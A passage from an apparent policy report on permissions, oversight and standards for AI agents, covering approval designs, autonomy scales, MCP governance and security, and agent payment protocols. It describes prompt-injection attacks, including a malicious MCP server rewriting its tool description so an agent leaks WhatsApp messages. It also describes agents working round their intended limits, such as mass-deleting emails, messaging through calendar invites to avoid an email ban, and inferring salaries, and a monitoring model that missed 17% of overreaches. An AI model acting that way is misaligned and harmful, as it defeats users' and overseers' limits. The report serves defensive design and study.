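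Some of these measures would cost their users money. Shavit and colleagues note that using the same model to check everything an agent writes could double the computing bill, so deployers competing on price may cut back on monitoring. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues propose "safety floors", which are checks on financial or health tasks that nobody may skip for speed. The payment cap in the ten-firm game had the same weakness, and a floor needs someone outside the market to enforce it. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%* quotes Microsoft as writing that it would build safe AI "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability". Its competitors' documents contain no promise this strong, but Microsoft had not yet had to make that compromise.

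Responsibility is the least settled part of these rules. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the company's internal standard now has separate chapters for developers and deployers. Shavit and colleagues also used this division, and EU law has a similar one. Business software executives interviewed for ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* mostly placed responsibility on the organisation that deploys the agent. Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make wanted a named owner for every important workflow: "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." Most of those interviewed work for software vendors, which have an interest in their customers taking the blame, but requiring a named owner who can suspend the agent is sensible in any case.

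### How products ask for permission

The most common design sorts actions into those the agent may take freely, those it must ask about and those it may not take at all. For example, a user can let Claude read a calendar without asking but require approval before it sends an invitation. By default, Claude Code may read files in the folder where the user opened it. It asks before changing anything, unless the user has given lasting permission for that kind of action.

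Approving each action works well for short tasks. Errors become more likely as tasks get longer. If each action has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a run of 100 actions has a 63% chance of at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But checking every action could mean 100 prompts, and users start to ignore them.

Approving a whole plan moves the user's decision to the start of the task. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent first reads the relevant files and asks questions, but can't change anything. It then presents a plan, which the user can edit, approve or reject. An accounts-payable agent might propose to pay 38 invoices worth $61,000, and the finance manager could strike out two of them. But the plan has to be short enough to read, and it won't cover every problem that comes up. In Anthropic's example, Claude is filing travel expenses when the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding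 a nightly cap. Claude doesn't know the cap, so it asks whether to look up the company's expense policy.

The agent can also work freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. In a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that publishes technical guidance, Anthropic (2026) argued that a tighter sandbox reduces the need for approvals, because even a model that has been tricked can do only limited damage. The company singled out control of outgoing network traffic, the route by which data would leave. But a sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it, so an agent confined to one folder can still delete everything in that folder.

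Finally, a second model can review the agent's actions and stop the ones that look dangerous. Shavit and colleagues described this in 2023 and warned that hidden instructions that fool the agent may also fool the second model. Anthropic added this kind of review to Claude Code in March 2026 as "auto mode". In the company's own small test on real cases where the agent had overreached, the second model missed 17%.

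AI companies' practices have partly converged. In early 2026, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let users approve some actions in advance, confine the agent to a sandbox, or turn approvals off. Their default settings differed, according to the companies' documentation.

| Agent | Editing a file in the project folder | Sandbox | Switching off all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Asks first | Optional | Possible |
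| Codex (OpenAI) | Edits without asking, in a folder under version control | On by default, with no network access | Possible |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Asks first | Optional | Possible |

OpenAI relied more on the boundary, and Anthropic and Google relied more on the user's attention. Neither choice is clearly safer, since a programmer can easily undo an edit in a version-controlled folder. Anthropic and OpenAI both put "dangerously" in the name of the command that turns approvals off, while Google called its version "yolo". This is fairly good evidence that companies copy the choices their competitors offer users sooner than they copy their competitors' limits, at least in tools for programmers. No standards body had asked them to offer the same choices.

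### Five levels, and a certificate

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a scale of autonomy based on what the user does. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user, and treat it as a choice developers can make separately from the agent's abilities. In their running example, a user requests a report on the use of generative AI in the United States, and the model and tools stay the same at every level.

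| Level | The user's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises papers on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the tasks, and the user can edit or take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice; the user can pause it and request changes |
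| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs a password, gets stuck or is about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

Levels 3 and 4 differ most clearly at the end of the task, when a level 3 agent asks what the user wants from the report and a level 4 agent asks the user to confirm the bullet-pointed document it has already chosen.

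Feng and colleagues also suggested that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit like METR, could issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools, instructions and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and a written case that it stays at or below that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. A new tool or a different environment would invalidate the certificate. That is a reasonable precaution, but developers add tools and replace models often, so the outside body could have a lot of testing to do, even with the faster renewal that Feng and colleagues suggest for minor changes.

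A more basic problem is that the proposed test could partly measure ability, which Feng and colleagues set out to separate from autonomy. Evaluators first run the agent without any help, and rate it level 5 if it reaches a set success rate. If it doesn't, they repeat the tasks with increasing user involvement until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. An agent designed to consult its user and an agent that needs hints to finish could therefore both be rated level 3.

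Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil object that the scale gives no procedure for judging an agent's abilities or the consequences of its mistakes. Their own scheme includes such a procedure and rates capability and permission separately. Reviewers start from the highest autonomy level that the capability rating allows and move down until the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the team has to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to end up in the lower three levels. They also stress that how easily an action can be undone depends on the job, since a coding agent's changes to a repository are easy to reverse but commands sent to a chemical plant are not.

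The two schemes differ on simple systems. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised, which they would call highly autonomous. Under the ExxonMobil scheme, a low capability rating limits an agent to a low autonomy level, even though Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope. For an accounts-payable agent that only matches invoices, Feng and colleagues' view seems more useful, because a narrow scope can make a weak agent safe to leave unsupervised.

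The level numbers don't match either. An agent that asks before every irreversible payment is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale but probably at A3 on ExxonMobil's, where A4 means that nobody approves individual actions. Carmakers had the same confusion over "level 4" until regulators adopted SAE's scale. Vocabulary for agents has spread less easily than the hypothesis predicts, perhaps because no regulator has yet made companies choose one scale.

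### Do people still check?

All of these designs rely on people reading what they approve. Shavit and colleagues worried about users becoming a "rubber stamp" and asked whether reviews should have a minimum length, without suggesting one. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure could mean users had stopped reading, or that Claude rarely proposed anything objectionable.

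Most independent evidence comes from older kinds of prompt. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users clicked past 70% of the warnings about a site's encryption, while Firefox users, who saw a different design, clicked past 33%. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians in hospitals overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct, but people may learn to dismiss the useful ones too.

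Tomašev and colleagues would therefore vary the effort that approval takes. Routine, low-risk steps would go through without interruption, while uncertain or critical ones might require the approver to write a justification. They also want agents to hand some ordinary tasks back to people, so that the people who judge an agent's work don't forget how to do it themselves.

Anthropic's study *Measuring Agent Autonomy* (2026) has the largest body of data on actual behaviour. The company analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other firms had built on its models. New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the work Claude does in response to one message),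 against 5% for new users. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

Anthropic concludes that "oversight has not decreased, it has moved". New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. The company therefore argues for making agents easy to follow and interrupt rather than adding ever more detailed permission prompts.

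The same numbers could also mean that users have tired of the prompts. A new user can reject an action at the prompt, but a user who has turned prompts off can only interrupt the agent after it has started, so some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections without adding any oversight. Interrupting at that point is usually fine for code but too late for an email. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more skilled or more trusting from the start than those who left after ten.

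A better test would compare how many harmful actions each group fails to stop, which interruption rates don't measure. Anthropic's reading seems plausible for programmers, who can see errors quickly and reverse them. It seems less plausible for payments, where a user may not notice an error until $4,000 is missing.

Part of the oversight now comes from the agent itself. Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice its rate on the simplest ones. Users interrupted only slightly more often on complex tasks. Anthropic takes the increase in questions as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. But a model won't ask when it is confidently wrong, and Anthropic admits that Claude Code may not always stop at the right moments.

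For agents built by other companies, the study used a sample of nearly a million actions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Claude made these classifications, mostly from single actions, and could not tell whether the person involved was paying attention.

### What other developers disclose

Anthropic told NIST that no single company's users are representative, and called for more companies to publish such data. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, and another company's customers might behave differently. Publishing was also in Anthropic's interest, since the results support the kind of product it sells.

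Other developers have disclosed much less. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Leon Staufer and colleagues collected public information on 30 widely used agents and invited their developers to correct it. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information on outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

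As with the White House commitments, a lack of documents doesn't prove that companies ran no tests. But customers usually can't compare how reliably two agents ask before taking irreversible actions. Anthropic makes a similar complaint about resistance to hidden instructions, which each company tests by its own method.

The index also classified the agents by Feng and colleagues' five levels, putting browser agents mostly at levels 4 and 5. This gave the scale some use outside the essay that introduced it, although Feng also co-wrote the index.

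### Harm within granted permissions

An agent can also do damage without exceeding its permissions. Anthropic describes a user who tells an agent to "delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user wants to delete only last month's emails from that person, but the agent deletes both groups in full. If the inbox held 600 emails from the last month and 300 from that person, with 25 in both groups, the agent would delete 875 emails instead of 25.

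Nobody attacked the agent, and the user had given it permission to delete emails. The instruction, read literally, even supports what it did. In a subtler case, an agent without email access needs to send someone a message, so it writes the message in the description of a calendar invitation. It used only the calendar, which it was allowed to use, but it defeated the purpose of keeping it out of email. In Anthropic's third example, an agent that can't open the personnel system works out salaries from budgets and offer letters in shared folders.

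A rule that always allows deletion would not prevent the email error, and neither would a sandbox that contains the inbox. If the agent asked for approval of each of the 875 deletions, the user would probably lose patience before noticing the mistake. A plan that listed "delete 875 emails" would give the user a good chance of noticing it, and a trash folder that keeps deleted emails for 30 days would make the error easy to reverse. None of these designs would prevent the salary inference, because each document looks harmless on its own.

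Better instructions would help, but users can't foresee every way an agent might carry out a task. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents should, by default, prefer the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. In the email example, that would mean deleting the 25 or asking first. But if the user did want all 875 deleted, an agent that deleted only the 25 would have done 3% of the job.

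Anthropic told NIST that the agency's guidance had no category for failures in which an agent follows its permissions and still harms its user. NIST defines a cybersecurity incident partly as something that happens "without lawful authority", and its guidance on AI security covers outside attackers and people who deliberately misuse a system. Anthropic asked NIST to develop shared terms for these failures so that developers could count and compare them, and advised against mandating particular designs while the technology was changing quickly.

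Anthropic was in effect asking for a common vocabulary without common limits. It had an interest in that outcome, because it would have to follow any limits that NIST's work led to. The email case still supports part of Anthropic's argument, because a cap on deletions would have to be below 875 to prevent the mistake, and would then also block a user who meant the same instruction literally.

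## 2024–2026: How Anthropic's tool protocol passed to a shared foundation

In its March 2026 letter to NIST, Anthropic cited its own Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a shared standard that had spread quickly. MCP is a common format for connecting AI models to outside software such as databases, calendars and accounting systems. Anthropic released it in November 2024, its largest competitors adopted it within six months, and Anthropic donated it to a new foundation in December 2025. MCP can carry a fairly detailed permission from a user to the software an agent works with, but it leaves the choice of permission almost entirely to the companies that build and run that software.

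### One tool call, from request to result

Before MCP, developers usually wrote a separate connector for each pair of AI application and service, so connecting 10 applications to 20 services could take 200 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service implements the protocol once, for a total of 30 implementations.

The host is the application a person uses, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. A client inside the host handles the connection to one server, a program that gives access to a service. The server offers tools that each do one job, such as looking up an invoice.

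Suppose a finance department connects its accounts-payable agent to the accounting system. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, describes the exchange:

1. The client asks the server which tools it has. The server returns a list with a name, a description and the required inputs for each. One entry might be "get_invoice", which needs an invoice number.
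2. The model reads the list, picks this tool and supplies the number 4471.
3. The host may show the request to a person for approval. The client then sends it to the server.
4. The server checks the input, looks up the invoice and returns the result, say $4,300 owed to a known supplier.
5. The host passes the result to the model, which decides what to do next.

If the invoice doesn't exist, the server returns an error message in words so that the model can correct the request and try again. The server can also return a question instead of a result. For example, a "pay_invoice" tool might return a question about whether the user really wants to send $4,300. The client then repeats the original request with the answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use such questions before a query deletes data, according to a comment in the release announcement from Model Context Protocol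 (2026). But the server receives only a data field marked "accept", so it has to rely on the client to get the answer from a person.

The July version also made each request self-contained. Under the previous version, a server could open a session with a client, and later requests had to reach a copy of the server that recognised that session. Now any copy can answer any request, which makes large services easier to run. A tool that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, gives the model an identifier to send back later. The identifier isn't meant to prove that the caller may use the basket, so a server with logins should check this on every call.

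### Tokens and scopes

MCP relies on OAuth for permissions. The application receives a token instead of the user's password. The token is a string of characters that the application attaches to each request, and anyone who holds it can normally use it, including a thief. A short label attached to the token, called a "scope", describes a kind of access, such as "files:read" or "files:write". The scope need not mention amounts, suppliers or an end date.

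The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) explains how a client gets a token. The client first contacts the server without one. The server rejects the request, and its response indicates where to get a token and should also list the required scopes. The client then opens a web page where the user logs in and approves the access, and an authorisation server issues the token. The authorisation server may belong to the service or to a separate company.

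The client must name the server it wants the token for, and each server must reject tokens meant for another. Otherwise, a malicious weather server could use the token an agent sent it to read the user's invoices. An agent connected to many services could also be tricked into sending one service's login code to another, so the July version requires the client to check which authorisation server sent the code, if the reply includes that information.

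An agent may discover halfway through a task that its token doesn't permit the next step. Suppose the accounting server uses the labels "payments:small" and "payments:large", with the boundary at $5,000, and an agent that has only the first tries to pay $6,200. The server can determine from the amount that the payment needs the second label, and refuse it. The client can then apply for a new token, and the authorisation server can ask the finance manager to approve it. MCP can carry every step of this escalation, but the accounting system's designers chose the labels and the boundary, and the messages would take the same form if they had set it at $50,000.

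The escalation can also leave the agent with more authority than it needs. The specification recommends that the client request its earlier scopes along with the new one, so that it doesn't lose access mid-job. After the manager approves one large payment, the new token may therefore permit others until it expires. An authorisation server could make the token expire after ten minutes, but MCP doesn't require that. The OAuth extension by Lodderstedt and colleagues, which can describe a single payment, would fit this case better, but it isn't among the OAuth documents that the MCP specification lists as its basis.

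### What the specification requires and what it recommends

Technical specifications use "must" for a rule that a product has to follow to conform, and "should" for a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. The July version of MCP mostly uses "must" in its rules about tokens and "should" in its rules about people.

| Matter | Strength in the July 2026 version |
|---|---|
| A person can refuse a tool call | Should |
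| The application asks for confirmation of sensitive operations | Should |
| The user sees what the agent is about to send | Should |
| The application keeps a log for audits | Should |
| The server uses MCP's authorisation scheme at all | Optional |
| A server with that scheme rejects tokens meant for others | Must |
| The client asks only for the scopes it needs | Should |
| The server has "proper access controls" | Must, but the text doesn't define "proper" |

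Developers also have different reasons to follow the two kinds of rule. Servers refuse requests from a client that handles tokens wrongly, so its developer has to fix it. But a client that never asks anyone for approval can still connect, and the server can't detect the omission. The need for interoperability therefore makes developers follow much of the format without anyone inspecting their clients, but it doesn't make them include the approval prompt.

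Some of this flexibility is justified, because a strict rule would probably produce many prompts that users don't read. But the recommendation is the same for a tool that checks the weather and one that empties a bank account, apart from a general reference to "sensitive operations".

### How MCP spread

Microsoft added MCP to Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, in March 2025. OpenAI announced support the same month, and Google followed in April. None of them had to give up much, since Anthropic had published the specification and free code libraries. A company that supported MCP could also immediately use the servers other developers had written. As in the ten-firm game, free software made joining easier, and each new participant made the format more useful to the next.

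On 9 December 2025, the Model Context Protocol project announced that it was joining the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had founded the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic donated the protocol. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and Block contributed an agent called goose. TechInformed reported that products including ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editors Cursor and Visual Studio Code already used the protocol by the time Anthropic donated it.

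The download figures are large but hard to interpret. In July 2026 the MCP project reported that its main code libraries were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reported over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Many of these downloads can come from automated systems that fetch the same libraries repeatedly. A company whose test system rebuilds one program 200 times a day can add 6,000 downloads a month, even if no agent ever makes a call through MCP. The growth is still good evidence that developers are building with MCP, since repeated downloads presumably inflated the earlier figures too.

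Data from individual services is better evidence of use. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, says that agents now make nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries each month, and credits MCP. The figure is from one company's promotional comment in the July announcement, but it does measure work that agents did.

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 members on 22 October 2026. Those who joined in the preceding quarter include Ant Group, the Gates Foundation, Royal Bank of Canada and, as an associate member, NIST. Membership shows that an organisation wants to be involved in agent standards, but not that it uses MCP, because the foundation also hosts other projects. Nor does it show that members such as the Gates Foundation and Ant Group put the same limits on their agents.

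### Google's Agent2Agent protocol

Google announced a companion protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025 with more than 50 partners. MCP connects an agent to tools, while A2A connects it to other agents, which may belong to other companies. For example, the accounts-payable agent might need to ask a haulage firm whether a delivery arrived. The haulier's agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its skills, address and the kind of login it requires. The accounts-payable agent sends a message, and the haulier's agent can open a task and report whether the task is in progress, needs more information, has finished or has failed. Neither agent has to reveal its instructions, tools or reasoning to the other.

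Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, less than three months after announcing it. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined the project at the start, and IBM later merged a rival protocol into it. Anthropic kept MCP for just over a year before handing it over. Google had more reason to hurry because A2A didn't yet have MCP's following, and competitors are less likely to adopt a protocol that a rival can change at will.

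A2A has much the same gap as MCP. An agent card can specify that callers must log in with OAuth, but the haulier decides what each caller may ask for. A common message format also doesn't settle how much of its authority one agent should pass to another. In its letter to NIST, Anthropic called permissions between agents a significant unsolved challenge and expected the right approach to depend on how each system is built.

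### Who governs MCP

The foundation's board controls the budget and decides which projects to admit, while MCP's maintainers decide what the protocol contains. Under MCP's published governance rules, maintainers take part as individuals and no company has a reserved seat. The two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, hold final authority. Soria Parra helped invent MCP at Anthropic. Delimarsky, an Anthropic employee who previously worked at Microsoft, became a Lead Maintainer in April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The six other Core Maintainers include engineers from Amazon Web Services, Google and OpenAI.

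Anyone can propose a change. Under the procedure that Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced in July 2025, the proposer writes a document and works with a maintainer who agrees to sponsor it. The Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Since the July 2026 release, a change to the standard also needs a matching test before it can become final, so that developers can check whether their software follows the standard.

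The Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. According to the Model Context Protocol contributor ladder, they hold the role for life, and if one leaves, the other chooses the successor. Changing these rules requires the approval of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and of a Linux Foundation company. Only a Lead Maintainer may propose a change, so the other six could not call a vote to abolish the veto.

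Open-source projects often work this way, and the arrangement has some safeguards. Maintainers must record their decisions and the discussions behind them, and the licence lets anyone copy the specification and develop it separately. But a breakaway version would start with few compatible servers, so the network effects that helped MCP spread also make the people who run it harder to displace.

The US National Security Agency rightly calls MCP a "de facto standard". MCP wouldn't easily qualify as a consensus standard under the US government's definition because, although it does well on openness, its rules don't require a balance of interests and describe no appeal against a Lead Maintainer's veto.

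### Do foundations outpace standards bodies?

Anthropic told NIST that foundations can produce credible standards without the overhead and delays of traditional standards bodies, citing MCP as its example. It argued that no formal process could have matched the protocol's pace, and that the donation then supplied the neutral governance a standard needs for broad legitimacy. It added that open protocols make AI companies compete on their models rather than on private connections to other services. It asked the government to take observer or advisory roles in such foundations so that officials could contribute while standards were still being developed.

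The history of MCP supports only part of this. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted the protocol at least seven months before the foundation existed, while Anthropic controlled it. Their decisions show how fast a single company can work when its competitors want the result. The July 2026 version, the first since the donation, is a fairer test of the foundation. It came eight months after the previous version and changed the protocol's basic design. IEEE's committee on automated driving took 28 months to go from its announcement to a published standard. But the committee had to negotiate assumptions about safety, while MCP's maintainers were mostly deciding how computers should exchange messages, so the type of institution explains only some of the difference.

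Large members could still steer the protocol without owning any seats. Designing a change takes months, and big companies can pay engineers to do it. Amazon contributed the extension for long-running tasks. A group studying new warning labels for tools has participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Cloudflare and Anthropic. These companies will have to write the labels for the servers they run and build agents that act on them. They know the problems best, but any label that makes an agent stop and ask also slows down their own products.

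The security record is a stronger objection. MCP's first version had no standard authorisation scheme. One was added in March 2025, the month OpenAI announced its support and before most of the growth, but developers had already built servers without it. In May 2026, the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) concluded that the protocol had spread faster than its security model had developed. The agency found that many products had no login, that users often didn't learn when an approved server gained new abilities, and that the specification had no rules for when tokens must expire or how to cancel them.

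The NSA described a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server offered a harmless tool when the user installed it, then changed the tool's description after the second use. The new description contained instructions to fetch the user's messages from the legitimate server and hand them over. The user had approved both servers, but that approval gave no protection once the malicious server changed its tool.

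The July version fixed some of these problems. The security company Akamai says that eliminating protocol sessions removed the risk of attackers hijacking them, but warns that the new version leaves important security boundaries to individual developers. It also still only recommends that servers announce changes to their tools. Fixes take longer now that so many products depend on the protocol. The maintainers now promise to wait at least twelve months after declaring a feature obsolete before removing it, which helps developers but also keeps old designs in use.

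In its letter, Anthropic concedes much of the point, saying that the industry rewards companies for "shipping fast and connecting broadly" and has no shared idea of what counts as secure enough. Anthropic responds by curating servers for Claude's directory, which listed over 950 reviewed servers in July, and advises people to try any others in a sandbox first. This is sensible, but it means that one company's review team, rather than the shared protocol, limits which tools agents use.

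People who don't build agents have little say in MCP. A supplier may lose business when a customer's agent wrongly rejects its invoices, but it has no representative among MCP's maintainers. It could submit a proposal if it knew the protocol well enough and found a sponsor. The foundation's members include universities and charities, but membership gives them no vote on MCP. Formal standards bodies don't necessarily represent affected people better. All eight voting members of IEEE's working group on automated driving are companies, and none represents pedestrians.

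Anthropic also wrote that foundations help keep standards "under American stewardship". That may appeal to a US agency, but it is an odd reason to recommend a neutral institution, and the foundation's Chinese members may not share the aim. Anthropic's argument works best for message formats, where mistakes cause failed connections and the companies that made the mistakes pay to fix them. It is weaker for limits, because much of the harm from a missing limit falls on people who have no part in writing the standards.

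### How far MCP carries a permission

MCP recommends in general terms, but does not require, that an agent have only the permissions its task needs. Limiting permissions this way also depends on careful server developers. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client should request all the scopes on the server's published list. The list is meant to be minimal, but a careless developer could include every scope. The NSA gives the example of a server for GitHub, the code-hosting service, where users granted access to all their projects at once. A compromised tool could then copy material from a private project into a public one.

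A server can also give its tools four labels, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. An application might use them to let an agent read invoices freely but ask a person before the agent deletes one. Without labels, the application should assume the worst. But a malicious server can label a destructive tool read-only, so applications must not rely on labels from servers they don't trust. Justin Spahr-Summers, MCP's other inventor, asked during the original discussion what use such labels were. Model Context Protocol (2026) answered in March that labels can guide approval prompts, but anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox.

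Labels on individual tools also don't show the dangers of combining those tools. The programmer Simon Willison has warned about agents that can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages out. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry could make such an agent leak the private data. Each of the three permissions is reasonable for some task, and MCP makes it easy to connect tools that together supply all of them. GitHub and OpenAI engineers have proposed labels that would help an application detect the combination, but the proposal was still a draft in the latest list from the MCP group working on labels.

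A company that wants a firm limit can enforce one on top of MCP. Since July, requests sent over the web have to repeat the tool's name in a header, a line that other software can read without opening the message. A server can also have the client copy an input into a header, such as an amount in cents. The finance department could place a filter between its agent and the accounting system to block every "pay_invoice" request above 500,000 cents. These headers make the $5,000 cap easier to enforce, but the department still has to choose the figure, buy the filter and decide who handles the rejected invoices.

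Few users seem to limit their agents when doing so is optional. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, which prevents an agent from changing anything, and about 17% of its users had turned it on by March 2026. Many of the others presumably needed their agents to write code, so leaving it off wasn't necessarily careless.

The July version also marked for removal "Roots", one of the few core features that described limits on a server's access. Roots let an application tell a server which folders to work in, although the server could ignore the message. The maintainers now recommend passing folders as inputs to a tool or setting them on the server. The Agentic AI Foundation welcomed the change, arguing that limits on access belong in a server's settings, a tool's inputs or a policy system that the company itself controls.

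## 2025–2026: Standards for agents that spend money

A finance department can put a filter between its agent and the accounting system, but the merchant and the bank that issued the card can't see that filter. When an agent presents a valid card number, they have to guess whether its user wanted the purchase. Payment standards published since September 2025 give them a signed record of what the user allowed. Google and Mastercard wrote two of these standards and contributed both to an industry body, the FIDO Alliance, in April 2026. Users still choose their own spending limits, and the standards don't specify who pays when a limit is ambiguous.

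### How an instruction becomes a signed permission

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025. *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* reports more than sixty partners at launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. AP2 records permissions in "mandates", which are digitally signed data files. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a given signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, and any later change to the file invalidates it.

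AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably stop attackers from manipulating an agent with hidden instructions, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. It divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the order. The merchant sells them, and its payment processor collects the money. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's card details and releases a token for the purchase. The fifth role is the "trusted surface", the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate. It must run on ordinary code without a language model, so that a manipulated agent can't show the user one mandate and get another signed.

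The current version, 0.2, has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one specific order. Contentbase's *What Are AP2 Mandates?* and other older guides use the earlier names, "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
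|---|---|---|
| Open | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | Limits on amounts, payees, cards, dates and repeat payments |
| Closed | The order, signed by the merchant | The amount, payee, card and a code that identifies the order |
| Who checks it | The merchant | The credential provider, the payment processor and, where it takes part, the card network |

If the user is present, they see the final order and sign both closed mandates. If the user wants tickets that go on sale overnight, the purchase takes more steps:

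1. The agent drafts an open mandate of each type. The trusted surface displays them, the user confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and the user's key signs both. Each mandate names the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandates can't use them without the agent's secret key.
2. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket. The merchant signs the order, which fixes the items and the price.
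3. The agent writes a closed mandate of each type for this order and signs them with its own key.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which compares the purchase with the user's limits and releases a token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which compares the order with the items the user approved.
6. The payment processor checks that the token is for this order and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

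The merchant sees the items but doesn't need to see the spending limit. This protects the user, because a merchant that knew about a $300 limit could raise its price to $299. The protection is weaker when the merchant processes its own payments, as AP2 allows. The card issuer may receive the payment mandate, which identifies the order by a code but doesn't list its contents, so the issuer can't tell whether the money was spent on tickets or T-shirts from the same seller. In a dispute, an investigator can use the code to match the payment to the order.

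Under MCP, an agent's software should ask for approval, but nobody else can tell whether it did. AP2 requires other companies to check the user's limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires those checks to run in ordinary code, even if a company's own agent handles the conversation. A company that can't interpret a condition must treat it as failed, and can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final order. The decision can therefore go back to the user even if the agent doesn't notice a problem.

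AP2 still has weak points. It lets the agent's developer sign in place of the user, after collecting consent on the developer's own screen. In a dispute, the evidence that the user agreed would then come from the company whose agent is under suspicion. A hijacked agent could also make a duplicate purchase by ignoring the rule that an agent must receive a rejection of its first attempt before reusing an ordinary open mandate. The credential provider is allowed to reject the second purchase but doesn't have to, so a $300 limit on each payment might not stop the agent from spending $600. AP2 also doesn't cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another.

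### What Verifiable Intent adds

Mastercard launched Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, on 5 March 2026. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes it as a single tamper-resistant record of a consumer's identity, instructions and purchase. A summary on the Legal Context Protocol site divides the record into three layers. The card issuer signs the first, which ties a person to a card and lasts about a year. The user signs the second, which contains the instructions. The agent signs the third, which records the purchase and is needed only when the user is absent.

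The issuer's signature is the main addition. A merchant that has never heard of an agent's developer can check that a bank vouches for the cardholder and that the cardholder's device signed the instructions. AP2 permits a similar arrangement but also accepts the developer's word.

Verifiable Intent is also more specific than AP2 about time. According to the project's own description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the user's signed instructions last about 15 minutes when the user is present, and between 24 hours and 30 days when the agent works alone. AP2 recommends the shortest practical period without giving a number. A format can therefore include at least a rough shared limit, although this one restricts how long an agent may act and lets the user decide how much it may spend.

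The conditions a user can set are much the same as in AP2. A draft published through the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists merchants, items, payees, amounts, budgets and repeat payments. The draft argues that these conditions are incomplete because they don't tie a purchase to circumstances at the time the agent acts. For example, if a concert moves to another city after the user signs, the permission to buy tickets is still valid.

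In *FIDO's Agentic Commerce Blueprint Is a Major Step Forward*, Nate Soffio (2026) of the identity company Prove raises the further objection that neither specification settles how to verify the real identity behind an agent. Prove sells identity checks, so it has a commercial interest in this objection, but the objection is reasonable because all the later signatures would still be valid if a fraudster had opened the card account in someone else's name.

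### Two tickets at no more than $150 each

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy two concert tickets at no more than $150 each. The agent finds two at $140 each, plus a $25 booking fee per ticket. It may buy them if the limit applies to the ticket price alone, but not if the limit includes fees, which bring the cost to $165 per ticket.

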